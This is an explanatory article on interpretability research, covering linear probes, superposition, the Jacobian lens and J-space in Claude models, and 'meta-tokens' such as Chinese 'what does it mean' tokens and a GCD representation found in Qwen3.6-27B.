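# How many abstract concepts do language models hold beyond single tokens?

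## What would it mean for a language model to have a concept beyond a single token?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in and produces tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary and may be words, pieces of words, characters or short phrases. To get from one to the other, the network computes with long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, have found patterns in the activations that track recognisable things, such as a famous bridge, the mood of a film review or the day of the week. Some of these things have single-token names, but many concepts may not, including a country with a two-word name, an operation such as working out what an odd sentence means, and perhaps regularities for which no human language has a word. Nobody knows how many concepts of this kind a model holds.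 The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda raised the question in 2026, when he remarked that he expected many. Counting them first requires a clear definition of what qualifies.

### Tokens, layers and directions

As an example, we can give the unfinished sentence "The capital of New Zealand is" to Qwen3.6-27B, a model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2026 with weights anyone can inspect. Its Hugging Face model card, *Qwen3.6 27B*, lists 64 layers, a hidden dimension of 5,120 and a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, including filler entries.

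Software splits the sentence into tokens before the network receives it, probably six here, with "New" and "Zealand" separate. At each token's position, the network keeps a vector of 5,120 numbers called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the vector at "Zealand" encodes little more than that token's identity. Later layers add to it, and some bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector can come to reflect the "New" before it. At the last layer, a fixed table of numbers called the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into a score for each of the 248,320 tokens. "Wellington" should have one of the highest scores.

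Tokens therefore constrain the model at its input and output. The arithmetic does not require a vector in a middle layer, such as layer 30, to represent any single token.

A vector of 5,120 numbers is a point in a space of 5,120 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed line through that space. If a model uses a direction for some property, how far a vector extends along that line gives the property's strength at that token position. Researchers can change the residual stream as well as read it. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction while the model runs, so that the vector *h* becomes *h* + *av*, where *v* is the direction and *a* is the strength. If there were one direction for New Zealand and another for Australia, subtracting the first and adding the second should change "Wellington" to "Canberra". Ablation is a cruder operation that deletes the part of the vector along a direction.

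### Three ways to go beyond a token

"New Zealand" takes more than one token only because of how the vocabulary splits the name. A vocabulary with an entry for the whole name would make it a single token without changing the concept. For such names, the question is whether the model forms a single representation of the country after processing the tokens.

People need a phrase or a description to express some concepts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite a feature (a basic unit of a model's internal representation) in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to descriptions of trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. The feature is labelled "transit infrastructure". Another reader might have used five words to summarise what these examples have in common, so the length of the label reflects English more than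 it reflects the model.

A model can also have concepts that people have no word for. Training rewards any distinction that helps predict the next token, even one people don't make, and Beckmann and Queloz note that some of the resulting features will match no human concept. Evidence for these concepts is the hardest to find, because researchers usually recognise a concept by being able to name it.

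Findings about one of these kinds of concept do not carry over to the others. For example, a model might have a clear representation for every country but none for the task of working out what a sentence means.

The words "abstract" and "rich" also need definitions. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, define abstraction as invariance. A network represents a concept abstractly if its encoding stays the same under every change of input that preserves the concept, such as a change of language or format. In symbols, *f*(*t*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for each such change *t*. *Verbalizable Representations* applies the word to intermediate assessments, which are neither the raw input nor the predicted output, such as the recognition that a piece of code contains a bug. Under either definition, a physical place like New Zealand can be an abstract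 concept. "Rich" has no settled definition. A workable one is how much it takes to spell the concept out, so that "the writer suspects that this is a test" is richer than "test". Abstract concepts need not be rich. For example, "next" applies to almost anything but takes little to spell out.

### Tests for the presence of a concept

A concept here is something that a model represents consistently across differently worded contexts and uses in its processing. If Qwen3.6-27B has a concept of New Zealand, researchers should be able to decode it from the model's activations and find the same pattern for "Aotearoa" and the French "Nouvelle-Zélande". Altering that pattern should also change what the model writes.

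The usual tool for decoding is a linear probe, a simple classifier. Researchers collect vectors from many sentences, label each as being about New Zealand or not, and fit a weight to each of the 5,120 numbers in a vector so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

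A probe's success is weak evidence that a model has a concept, partly because the probe is trained and may just memorise which words belong to which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard precaution, a control task that gives word types random labels. If a probe does as well on the control task as on the real one, its success reveals little about the model.

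A probe for a concept may also succeed by decoding a related one. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the last digit, 1, and the carry, 2, both come from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by picking up the 21. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, measured how much this matters in two-digit addition and multiplication, using three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. Each cell in their analysis was one combination of model, task, layer, concept and preprocessing. Without preprocessing, they could decode the concept in 89% of 1,620 cells. They then checked whether the activations formed a definite geometric shape such as a helix, whether the evidence for that shape grew after they removed related concepts from the activations, and whether interfering with the shape changed the model's answer. Of the 1,330 cells that received a verdict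 on related concepts, only 46 (about 3.5%) met all the criteria. Kumar and colleagues regard this count as conservative, and most questions about concepts don't require a named shape.

Finally, a model may carry information that it does not use. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a representation has formed, which a probe can establish, from whether the model uses it, which takes an intervention to establish. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the features responsible for a probe's score hardly overlap with those that drive the generated text. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes recovered the count accurately from certain vectors, but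 replacing those vectors did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing vectors changed predictions even though probes had recovered little from them.

A failed probe also proves little. Lee and colleagues describe a small network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. Probes that classified discs as white or black reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. The network had represented the board all along, but in categories the researchers had not tried first. Probes for concepts that have no name could fail for the same reason.

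Invariance is a more demanding test. Opiełka and colleagues gave two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, prompts containing a few examples of a relation such as "antonym". The prompts were in English, in another language or in multiple-choice format. The researchers then looked for attention heads (components that move information between positions) whose output depended on the relation and little else, and summed the outputs of the best three to get a vector for each prompt. For prompts about the same concept, these vectors had an average similarity of 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open and multiple-choice questions, so the invariance was real but imperfect. They found no such stable vector for "previous" and "next". Instead, the models' representations clustered by familiar lists, such as the alphabet and the weekdays, or by whether the items were words or letters.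 So a model that has one abstract concept may lack another that seems just as simple to a person.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of cause-and-effect questions, uses a stricter test for decoding. It counts an answer as encoded only if the readout recovers it, recovers the opposite answer on a minimally altered version of the question, and does both where sham and random directions stay at chance. This rules out many accidental successes, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the encoded answer.

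The best-known demonstration that a model uses such a concept concerns the Golden Gate Bridge, whose name takes three words. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Anthropic's researchers examined a feature for the bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", to other languages and to images. It activated most strongly only for that bridge, so "bridge" or "famous landmark" would be a poor description of it. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in answer to unrelated questions, including one about the most calorific food at McDonald's. A model can use a concept without the concept determining every answer. Opiełka and colleagues found cases in which the model answered wrongly even though the vector for the correct relation was present, but adding these vectors to prompts that mixed two relations still shifted the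 answers.

### Is "red square" one concept or two?

All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch formalized the hypothesis in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*. They point out that, if it holds, one can interpret a model by computing its concept directions and control it by intervening along them.

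Lee and colleagues separate a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has known counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which one could count as seven concepts or as one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for the current type of language model, but grants that directions approximate some features well. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted among the features that are not directions. Lee and colleagues recommend that each claim specify its model, location, feature and dataset, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the label covers a family of hypotheses.

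If concepts are directions, a model soon runs out of perpendicular ones. Qwen3.6-27B has room for only 5,120, and its vocabulary alone is about 48 times as large. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model gives its features nearly perpendicular directions, so it can store more features than it has dimensions. This works as long as few features are active at once, though they still interfere with one another somewhat. Interference also affects experiments. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction recovered from a limited set of examples may contain other things that happened to occur alongside the target, so a direction for New Zealand might also partly represent rugby.

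When a model reads "a red square", it may use a stored concept, a single direction it has learned for red squares. Or it may combine two concepts by adding its direction for "red" to its direction for "square". A model could handle red squares well either way. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) treats this additive property, where the vectors of simple concepts sum to the vector of their composite, as a separate notion of linearity from the hypothesis that concepts are directions.

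A combination of simpler concepts can also pass every test in the previous section. For example, a probe can detect red squares by adding the readings for "red" and "square" and setting a threshold that neither reaches alone. The sum will be much the same for the French "carré rouge", and steering with it should produce red squares. A researcher who finds that every phrase on a list is decodable, invariant and effective may therefore have measured the model's ability to combine concepts and learned nothing about its stock of concepts.

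The number of concepts can differ greatly depending on whether we count whole sentence meanings or their parts. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) studied sentences like "the actor will see the chef", using 5 verbs and the same 77 occupations for subject and object. These combine into 29,645 sentence meanings, but the parts are only 82 words and three grammatical roles.

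Plain addition cannot fully explain how models combine concepts, though, because it doesn't record which ones belong together. "Actor" plus "see" plus "chef" gives the same total whoever does the seeing, and a red square beside a blue circle gives the same total as a blue square beside a red circle. Giving each pairing of word and role its own stored concept would fix this, but Zhang and McCoy judge that natural language would require a "hopelessly large" number of them. They propose that models bind each word to its role by a kind of multiplication and then add up the results. Fitted to three language models, this scheme accounted for over 60% of the variance in the vectors at the end of such sentences, and for over 90% in models built to represent whole sentences. The sentences all followed one rigid pattern, and the unexplained variance could reflect stored phrases or anything else that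 a list of subject, verb and object omits.

Some expressions have meanings that a model can't work out from their individual words. Red Square is a place in Moscow, but the meanings of "red" and "square" don't indicate that it is beside the Kremlin. Similarly, a model that knows the capital of New Zealand must have stored something about the two words together that neither supplies alone. "What does this mean?" is harder to classify because a model could build its meaning from the parts or store the whole question as a frequent operation.

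Researchers can test doubtful cases by removing the directions for the parts, such as "red" and "square", and checking whether something specific to red squares remains and still affects the output. If it does, the model has stored the concept. Kumar and colleagues ran a similar test on their arithmetic quantities, attributing any shape that was only a sum of related concepts to those concepts. They judged that 19% of the shapes belonged to the concept in question and 81% to related concepts, and the two groups affected the output about equally often. Arithmetic quantities determine one another, so we would expect many of the shapes to belong to related concepts, and the proportion may not hold for words.

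## How does the Jacobian lens read a model's concepts, and what can it not name?

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes a vector from the middle of a model and returns a ranked list of tokens, so researchers don't have to guess in advance what the vector might represent. Probes and invariance tests, by contrast, start from a concept a researcher has already chosen, such as New Zealand or the last digit of a product. Wes Gurnee and his colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

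The Jacobian lens can help us look for concepts beyond tokens, even though it can only return tokens. Once we know how much of a model's activity the lens accounts for, we also know how much is left over.

### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose we very slightly change the vector *h* at layer *l* and some token position. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the last layer's vectors at that position and later ones. For a small enough change, the relationship is linear, so doubling the change doubles the shift. A table of numbers called a Jacobian matrix describes this relationship. In Qwen3.6-27B, the table would have 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns. The entry in row *i* and column *j* would give the rate at which the *i*th number at the last layer changes as we change the *j*th number at layer *l*.

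The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt. Consider "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Sonnet 4.5 completes with "8". If the model represents a spider in its middle layers, strengthening that representation should make "8" more likely here, because the prompt asks about legs. In another prompt it might favour "web" or "venom". Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know what a vector disposes the model to say in general. They therefore averaged the Jacobian over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and within each passage over every position *t* and every position *t′* at or after it:

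*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(last layer, *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer *l*, *t*)

Effects that belong to one context should mostly wash out of this average, while a tendency to say "spider" sooner or later should remain.

The result is one fixed matrix per layer. To read a vector, we multiply it by *J*ₗ, which estimates its typical effect on the last layer. We then rescale the result as the model itself does before producing output, and multiply by the unembedding matrix *W* to get a score for each token. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

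lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J*ₗ*h*))

Apart from the rescaling, each token's score depends on a single row of the matrix product *WJ*ₗ. That row is a list of 5,120 numbers, so it defines a direction in the residual stream at layer *l*, called the token's J-lens vector. Researchers can steer with it or ablate it like any other direction.

Two older methods also turn middle-layer vectors into tokens. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, without *J*ₗ, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. The tuned lens trains a linear map for each layer to match the model's final output. The researchers compared all three methods on a two-step question whose answer was "red" and whose unspoken middle step was Mars. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but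 below about 58% of the model's depth it produced fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards.

The tuned lens fails here because it is trained to match the model's final output. Any early clue about the answer helps it do that, so it shows the answer instead of the steps that lead to it. The J-lens measures what a vector causes and doesn't need to be trained to predict anything. On six sets of prompts with known but unstated intermediate steps, it recovered those steps more reliably than the tuned lens or the logit lens, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token.

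### Swapping a spider for an ant

For the question about webs, the middle-layer readout contains "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this representation, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant". They measured how much of each word's J-lens vector the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts, leaving everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged. The model's top answer then changed from "8" to "6".

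They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping "8" for "6" directly, as we would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then looks up how many legs it has. If the vector for "spider" just contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should start to work at the same depth.

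A model can also use the same vector to answer several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes four questions about France's capital, language, continent and currency. When the vector for "France" was swapped for the one for "China", the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan".

Across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength. Countries had the highest success rate, at 42 of 48, while none of the 48 number swaps worked. Swaps tended to fail when the original word's J-lens vector was only weakly present beforehand. After a number swap, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original number, so it must have represented that number somehow. It may process small numbers through a separate mechanism. Or the concept of "three" it uses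 may not lie along the J-lens vector for "three", in which case the lens can miss even a concept that has a single-token name.

### How large is the J-space?

With one J-lens vector per token, Qwen3.6-27B would have far more vectors than dimensions. We could build practically any activation by adding and subtracting enough of them, so we learn nothing from being able to build a particular one. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more strictly, as the set of points we can reach by combining a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, without negative weights.

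The J-space is not a linear subspace. If we add two of its points, each made from a different set of 25 vectors, the sum may need 50 vectors and so fall outside the J-space. We can still split any activation into a J-space part, which is the nearest point in the J-space, and a remainder, which is what is left after subtracting that part.

The researchers estimated how many vectors are active at once by adding vectors until the next one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The median count in the middle layers was about 25. With that many vectors, the J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions achieved.

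J-lens vectors captured an even smaller share of individual concepts. To get a vector for what set each concept apart, the researchers recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. The best combination of 16 J-lens vectors captured a median of 6–7% of the resulting vector's variance.

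The figure of 25 is not a count of concepts. Anthropic describes the J-space as holding a few dozen concepts at a time, but *Verbalizable Representations* cautions that several vectors may together represent one broader concept. In an experiment with word lists, the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" after the model had read only "shark". When an 80-word list stuck to one category, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read only the first few. The researchers think the model was representing the category through its members. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were present at any comma across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in a single layer.

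A group of J-lens vectors can stand for something that none of them names alone. "Animal" has its own token, but the definition of the J-space doesn't restrict such groups to categories with short names. A person reading the list of tokens would have to notice what they had in common.

### Why can a small share of the variance matter?

In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When they swapped the J-lens vector for the chosen item with that of another item, the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials. They then split the concept vectors described above into their J-space part and the remainder, and repeated the swap with each, scaling all the changes to the same size. Swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. Swapping the remainder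 had no effect when they also held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, which stopped later layers from rebuilding the concept there.

Two-step questions gave a less extreme result. For each unspoken intermediate concept, such as China, the researchers built a vector from other prompts that implied it. The J-space part of this vector typically explained 10–15% of its variance, yet swapping that part alone redirected the answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the plain J-lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder redirected it in 28% of trials, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space contents fixed.

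This can happen because a part of the network that reads the residual stream along a direction *w* receives only the product *w* · *h*. Anything in *h* perpendicular to *w* contributes nothing, however large it is. Variance measures how long a component is, but doesn't show how strongly later layers respond to its direction. They seem to respond strongly to J-lens vectors. In the middle layers, the next block of neurons amplified these vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. A 7% share is also larger than it sounds, because variance scales with the square of length. A component with 7% of a vector's variance is about 26% as long as the vector.

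These experiments favour the J-space in one respect, because they measure importance by the model's output, and the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on that output. They show that the remainder contributes little to naming things or answering this type of question, but they don't establish what else it might do.

### What is in the remainder?

By the researchers' measure, at least nine-tenths of the variance lies outside the J-space. The lens may miss few abstract concepts if this remainder is mostly bookkeeping, but it could miss a great many if the remainder is full of ideas that don't map neatly onto tokens.

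Models also use some abstract information that the Jacobian lens doesn't show. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word should be an adjective, preceded by one of two questions. When asked for the next word, the model answered with the adjective "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts for the passage. When asked which part of speech would come next, words related to "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model must have used the grammatical property in both cases, since it chose a suitable word, but the label entered the J-space only when the task required naming it. The researchers found the same pattern for verb tense, British or American spelling, register, grammatical number and tone.

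The same separation appeared in a test of line lengths. When the model continued a text with regular line breaks, it broke its own lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readouts. Replacing any J-lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties didn't change the line breaks. But when the model was asked for the length of a line, it answered "46", number words appeared in the readouts at 20 positions, and the same swap changed the answer to "65".

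In another experiment, the researchers told the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. This raised "python" in the readouts but barely moved a linear probe for the programming language, from which they had removed the J-space part. Real Python code moved the probe strongly. For verb tense, they also found the reverse, where a sentence in the past tense had a large effect on the probe while "past" stayed far down the list of tokens.

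The lens therefore misses some concepts even when they have single-token names, such as "adjective", "past" and "python". The model was using abstract properties such as tense and part of speech outside the J-space. These properties are not rich, though, and linguists named them long ago. A model could represent many such properties without having any elaborate ideas that lack words.

Ablation gives a rough idea of what the rest of the activations can do without the J-space. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a range of middle layers, sparing those for tokens the model was about to say. Even with the widest range, performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, and performance on summarising, translating and writing sonnets dropped below that of an intact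 Haiku 4.5. On ordinary text the model remained fluent but lost some specific inferences about context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. This suggests that much of the abstract information about a situation passes through the J-space, at least when the model needs to use it flexibly.

The most direct evidence about the remainder comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features from a large learned dictionary. For each feature, the researchers used the J-lens to score every token and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few tokens. The scores for one feature, which represents numerical limits, peaked on "limits", "Limit" and the Spanish "lím". That feature was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to say any of those words. After excluding features that mainly drive the model's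 next-word output, the researchers counted at most about 15% of the dictionary as part of the J-space.

The rest were mostly low-level features, such as those for the loop variable in a countdown loop, the first digit of a page range in a citation, and section headings in academic papers. If these examples are typical, most of what the lens leaves out matters little to a search for abstract concepts.

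But the measure can't distinguish bookkeeping from an abstract concept that has no good word, because both would have scores spread thinly over many unrelated tokens. In a dictionary of one million features, the size for which the researchers plot these scores, 85% is 850,000 features. Even if only 1% of those were abstract concepts, there would be 8,500 of them. The researchers also warn that sparse autoencoders divide activations imperfectly and may merge things that should be separate.

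### Does the lens work on other models?

Neel Nanda and two of his students, who had an advance draft, rebuilt the lens for Qwen3.6-27B using only 25 passages and reproduced many of the main results, so the J-space is unlikely to be peculiar to Claude. On some of the Qwen prompts they examined, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate, which makes the sceptic's explanation harder to rule out for those prompts.

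The J-lens did worse in attempts on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. One independent researcher compared how well the J-lens and the logit lens recovered the model's own next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 in the medium version (355 million). Fitting the small version's J-lens on more text did not help.

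The J-lens's poor next-token predictions in GPT-2 are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because it was also the worst next-token predictor in Claude, where it was the best at finding unspoken intermediates. The GPT-2 comparison did not look for intermediates. However, the J-lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, which is closer to what it is meant to capture. A separate experiment on GPT-2 medium found that the averaged Jacobian gave too much weight to grammar and punctuation. Mixing in some of the logit lens improved the J-lens's next-token predictions, and at layer 12 the mixture slightly outperformed the logit lens alone. It is unclear whether small models lack a J-space or the lens needs adjusting to find it.

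### What can the lens not name?

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it has none for "prompt injection", a type of attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the readout contained "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries, and a person had to combine them. Long words also appeared only in part, with "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues have built extensions that read out longer words and phrases.

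Fragments of a word or phrase at least hint at a concept, but a concept that matches no particular word or phrase might raise hundreds of tokens slightly and none of them enough to reach the top of the list. The researchers acknowledge that the lens could miss such a concept even if the model represents it as a single direction. This is the most serious limitation for counting concepts beyond single tokens, because the lens may be most likely to miss the richest ones.

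The readout also doesn't show how concepts relate. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we know that all three are present but not which ones belong together, even if the model keeps track of that.

Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers usually make no sense. The model may not yet have formed anything it could put into words there, or the averaged Jacobian may be too crude to find it. Nonsensical readouts also appear occasionally in the middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations* offers three possible explanations: noise from the averaging, concepts without single-token names, or meaningful content that people fail to recognise. The paper doesn't count these cases systematically, so we can't tell how often the lack of a single-token name might be the reason.

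The concepts the lens can name also depend on which tokens a company included in its model's vocabulary. If two models represented the same idea in the same way but only one had a token for it, the lens would name the idea only in that model. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for some short Chinese phrases, such as the one for "what does it mean", which takes several tokens in English. Nanda's group found a few of these phrases, which they call meta-tokens, in Qwen's readouts.

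## What are meta-tokens, and how many have been found?

A meta-token is a token in a J-lens readout that gives non-obvious evidence of the kind of processing a model is doing. Camila Blank, Agam Bhatia and Neel Nanda introduced this sense of the term in July 2026 for a few tokens they had found in Qwen3.6-27B. In the question about the animal that spins webs, "spider" is not a meta-token, because it names something the question is about. "Gcd" (greatest common divisor) is a meta-token if it appears while the model is finding a lowest common multiple, because it hints at the method. The researchers call the search for such methods algorithm interpretability, in contrast to variable interpretability, which looks for the ideas and quantities the methods work on.

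Any count of meta-tokens is approximate because the definition is loose. What counts as non-obvious depends on the observer, and a token can qualify even if changing its own J-lens vector has no effect, as long as it corresponds to something in the model that does have an effect when changed. *Learned Meta-Tokens for Language Modeling* (Shah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in an unrelated sense, for special filler tokens inserted during training to help a model keep track of distant context.

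Nanda discusses four of Qwen's Chinese meta-tokens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write. He suspects, but hasn't shown, that English models have the same concepts and that the lens can't detect them there.

### "What does this mean?"

The researchers first noticed the Chinese tokens when they gave Qwen the words "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break. The words could be ordinary prose, but the line break suggests a poem or a song. At the break, Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" appeared in the readout shortly before "song" and "poem". With a clarifying prefix such as "A poem:", the Chinese tokens largely disappeared and the genre words came earlier.

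Four tokens, which the researchers call interpretative meta-tokens, behaved in much the same way: 什么意思 ("what meaning"), 是什么意思 and 是何含义 (both "what does it mean"), and 这句话 ("this sentence"). They also appeared on crossword clues, tweets, wordplay and short unclear sentences, and much less often in Wikipedia articles. They were most common on punctuation and line breaks, which fits a hypothesis that models use these positions to summarise the preceding text.

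To test whether Qwen uses these directions, the researchers steered against them on six prompts: two puns, two unfinished verses and two remarks tagged "(wordplay)". They generated 50 completions for each prompt, and another language model judged how often Qwen had recognised the context, counting only coherent, on-topic completions. As a control, they steered with random vectors. For every prompt and vector, they used the highest strength at which Qwen remained coherent.

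Steering against the meta-tokens consistently reduced recognition, while the random vectors had little or no effect. Qwen normally called "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" a classic pun, but when steered it listed the health benefits of eggs. It normally answered "Cats are my favorite animal (wordplay)" with puns like "purr-fect", but the steered model discussed how popular and clean cats are. The steered model also stopped rhyming when it continued a verse. The researchers chose these completions as illustrations, so they may be clearer than most.

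Fifty completions give a fairly steady estimate for one prompt, but six prompts are a small sample. The researchers chose these prompts because the meta-tokens were strongly present in them, regardless of how well steering worked. That is a fair way to test whether the tokens matter when they appear, but it can't show how often Qwen relies on them.

### Why did ablation fail where steering worked?

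When the researchers ablated the same directions, the model's behavior mostly stayed the same. This is a problem, because removing a direction that the model uses should change its answers. Their explanation is that the J-lens direction only approximates the one Qwen uses.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that Qwen represents "what does this mean?" along a direction *u* with strength 1, and that the J-lens direction *v* is 60 degrees from *u*, so the cosine between them is 0.5. Ablation removes only the part of the activation along *v*, which leaves the concept at 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 of its original strength. Steering can remove more, because subtracting *av* reduces the strength along *u* by 0.5*a*, and *a* = 2 brings it to zero.

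The same step also pushes the activation about 1.73 units at right angles to *u*, which is more than the size of the original concept. If the J-lens direction is this inaccurate, steering can do what ablation can't, but it also adds a large disturbance unrelated to the concept.

*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, an August 2026 follow-up by the same three researchers, supports part of this explanation. It changes how the lens traces effects back through the layers, so that fewer errors accumulate. The researchers then ablated the directions for unspoken intermediates, such as "Mars", on 30 two-step questions. On nearly all the models they tested, ablating the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than ablating the J-lens direction. J-lens directions therefore seem to miss part of what models use. The experiment didn't cover the interpretative meta-tokens, so an obvious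 next step is to repeat the pun test with R-lens ablation.

### Confusion, by-product or damage?

The four tokens might indicate only that Qwen is confused, not that it is trying to interpret the text. They appeared on a string of random characters, which has no meaning to work out. Nanda also says it is unclear whether the correct genre typically follows them.

The steering experiment can't show whether the direction represents interpretation or confusion, because subtracting it could stop Qwen from detecting that a sentence is odd, and Qwen may then never interpret the pun. Adding the direction to plain sentences would help distinguish the two. If Qwen's replies began to include interpretations of "The train leaves at nine", the direction would seem to represent interpretation. If they only requested clarification, confusion would be the better description.

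The tokens could also be a by-product of disambiguation, with Qwen working out the context by some other route. In that case, steering against them shouldn't have affected recognition, but it did. The failure of ablation is equally consistent with the by-product explanation and with an inaccurate direction, so only the steering results are evidence against the by-product explanation.

Those results would mean little if steering had simply damaged the model. Catching a pun is probably harder than listing facts about eggs, so a slightly impaired Qwen might miss the pun and still write fluent, relevant text. The random vectors are a good control because the researchers increased their strength to the same limit of coherence and recognition barely changed. A stricter control would be to steer against other tokens that are equally prominent in the readout for the same sentence, to test whether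 Qwen misses the pun whenever it loses a major part of that readout.

Nanda raises a related worry about some of Anthropic's own experiments. Steering may only make the model less likely to say certain words, and their absence then changes the rest of the answer. This could also be true of the puns, because Qwen's usual reply to the egg sentence explains the "double meaning" of "beat", and steering against "what meaning" might discourage that phrase.

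The verses and the remarks about cats are better evidence, since Qwen can rhyme or make a joke without mentioning meaning. But the steered verse in the published example, which begins "A beautiful illusion that deceives our eyes", still reads like poetry even though it no longer rhymes. Qwen therefore seems to have still represented what kind of text it was writing.

Nanda calls the steering results "decent evidence of a causal role". His best guess is that Qwen detects that a sentence is ambiguous and runs a subroutine to interpret it. This is plausible, but we can't infer much from six prompts about how general the subroutine is.

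### The lowest common multiple of 27 and 90

The researchers' arithmetic experiment makes a more exact prediction. The lowest common multiple (LCM) of two numbers is the smallest number that both divide into. One way to find it is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor (GCD). The GCD of 27 and 90 is 9, so:

27 × 90 = 2,430

2,430 / 9 = 270

The token "gcd" appeared in Qwen's workspace layers on every LCM question the researchers tried, but its J-lens vector had no causal effect on the answers. The researchers therefore looked for a representation of the GCD's value without using the lens. They averaged Qwen's activations at the end of 20 prompts whose numbers had a GCD of 9, then subtracted the average across all the GCDs in the experiment. The result was a direction for "the GCD is 9", and they built directions for other values in the same way.

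They then swapped the direction for 9 with the one for 3. A model that divides the product by the GCD should now calculate 2,430 / 3 = 810, and Qwen did answer 810. The researchers generated 50 completions per prompt, with 10 variations of each prompt and no written reasoning. They reported only results where more than 90% of completions started with a number.

The number 810 is hard to explain as random damage, and it doesn't fit the other method commonly taught in schools, which is to factorise the numbers and multiply the highest power of each prime. Since 27 = 3³ and 90 = 2 × 3² × 5, that method gives 2 × 3³ × 5 = 270. But 810 is 2 × 3⁴ × 5, with a higher power of 3 than either number contains. The researchers do not claim that Qwen's only method is dividing by the GCD.

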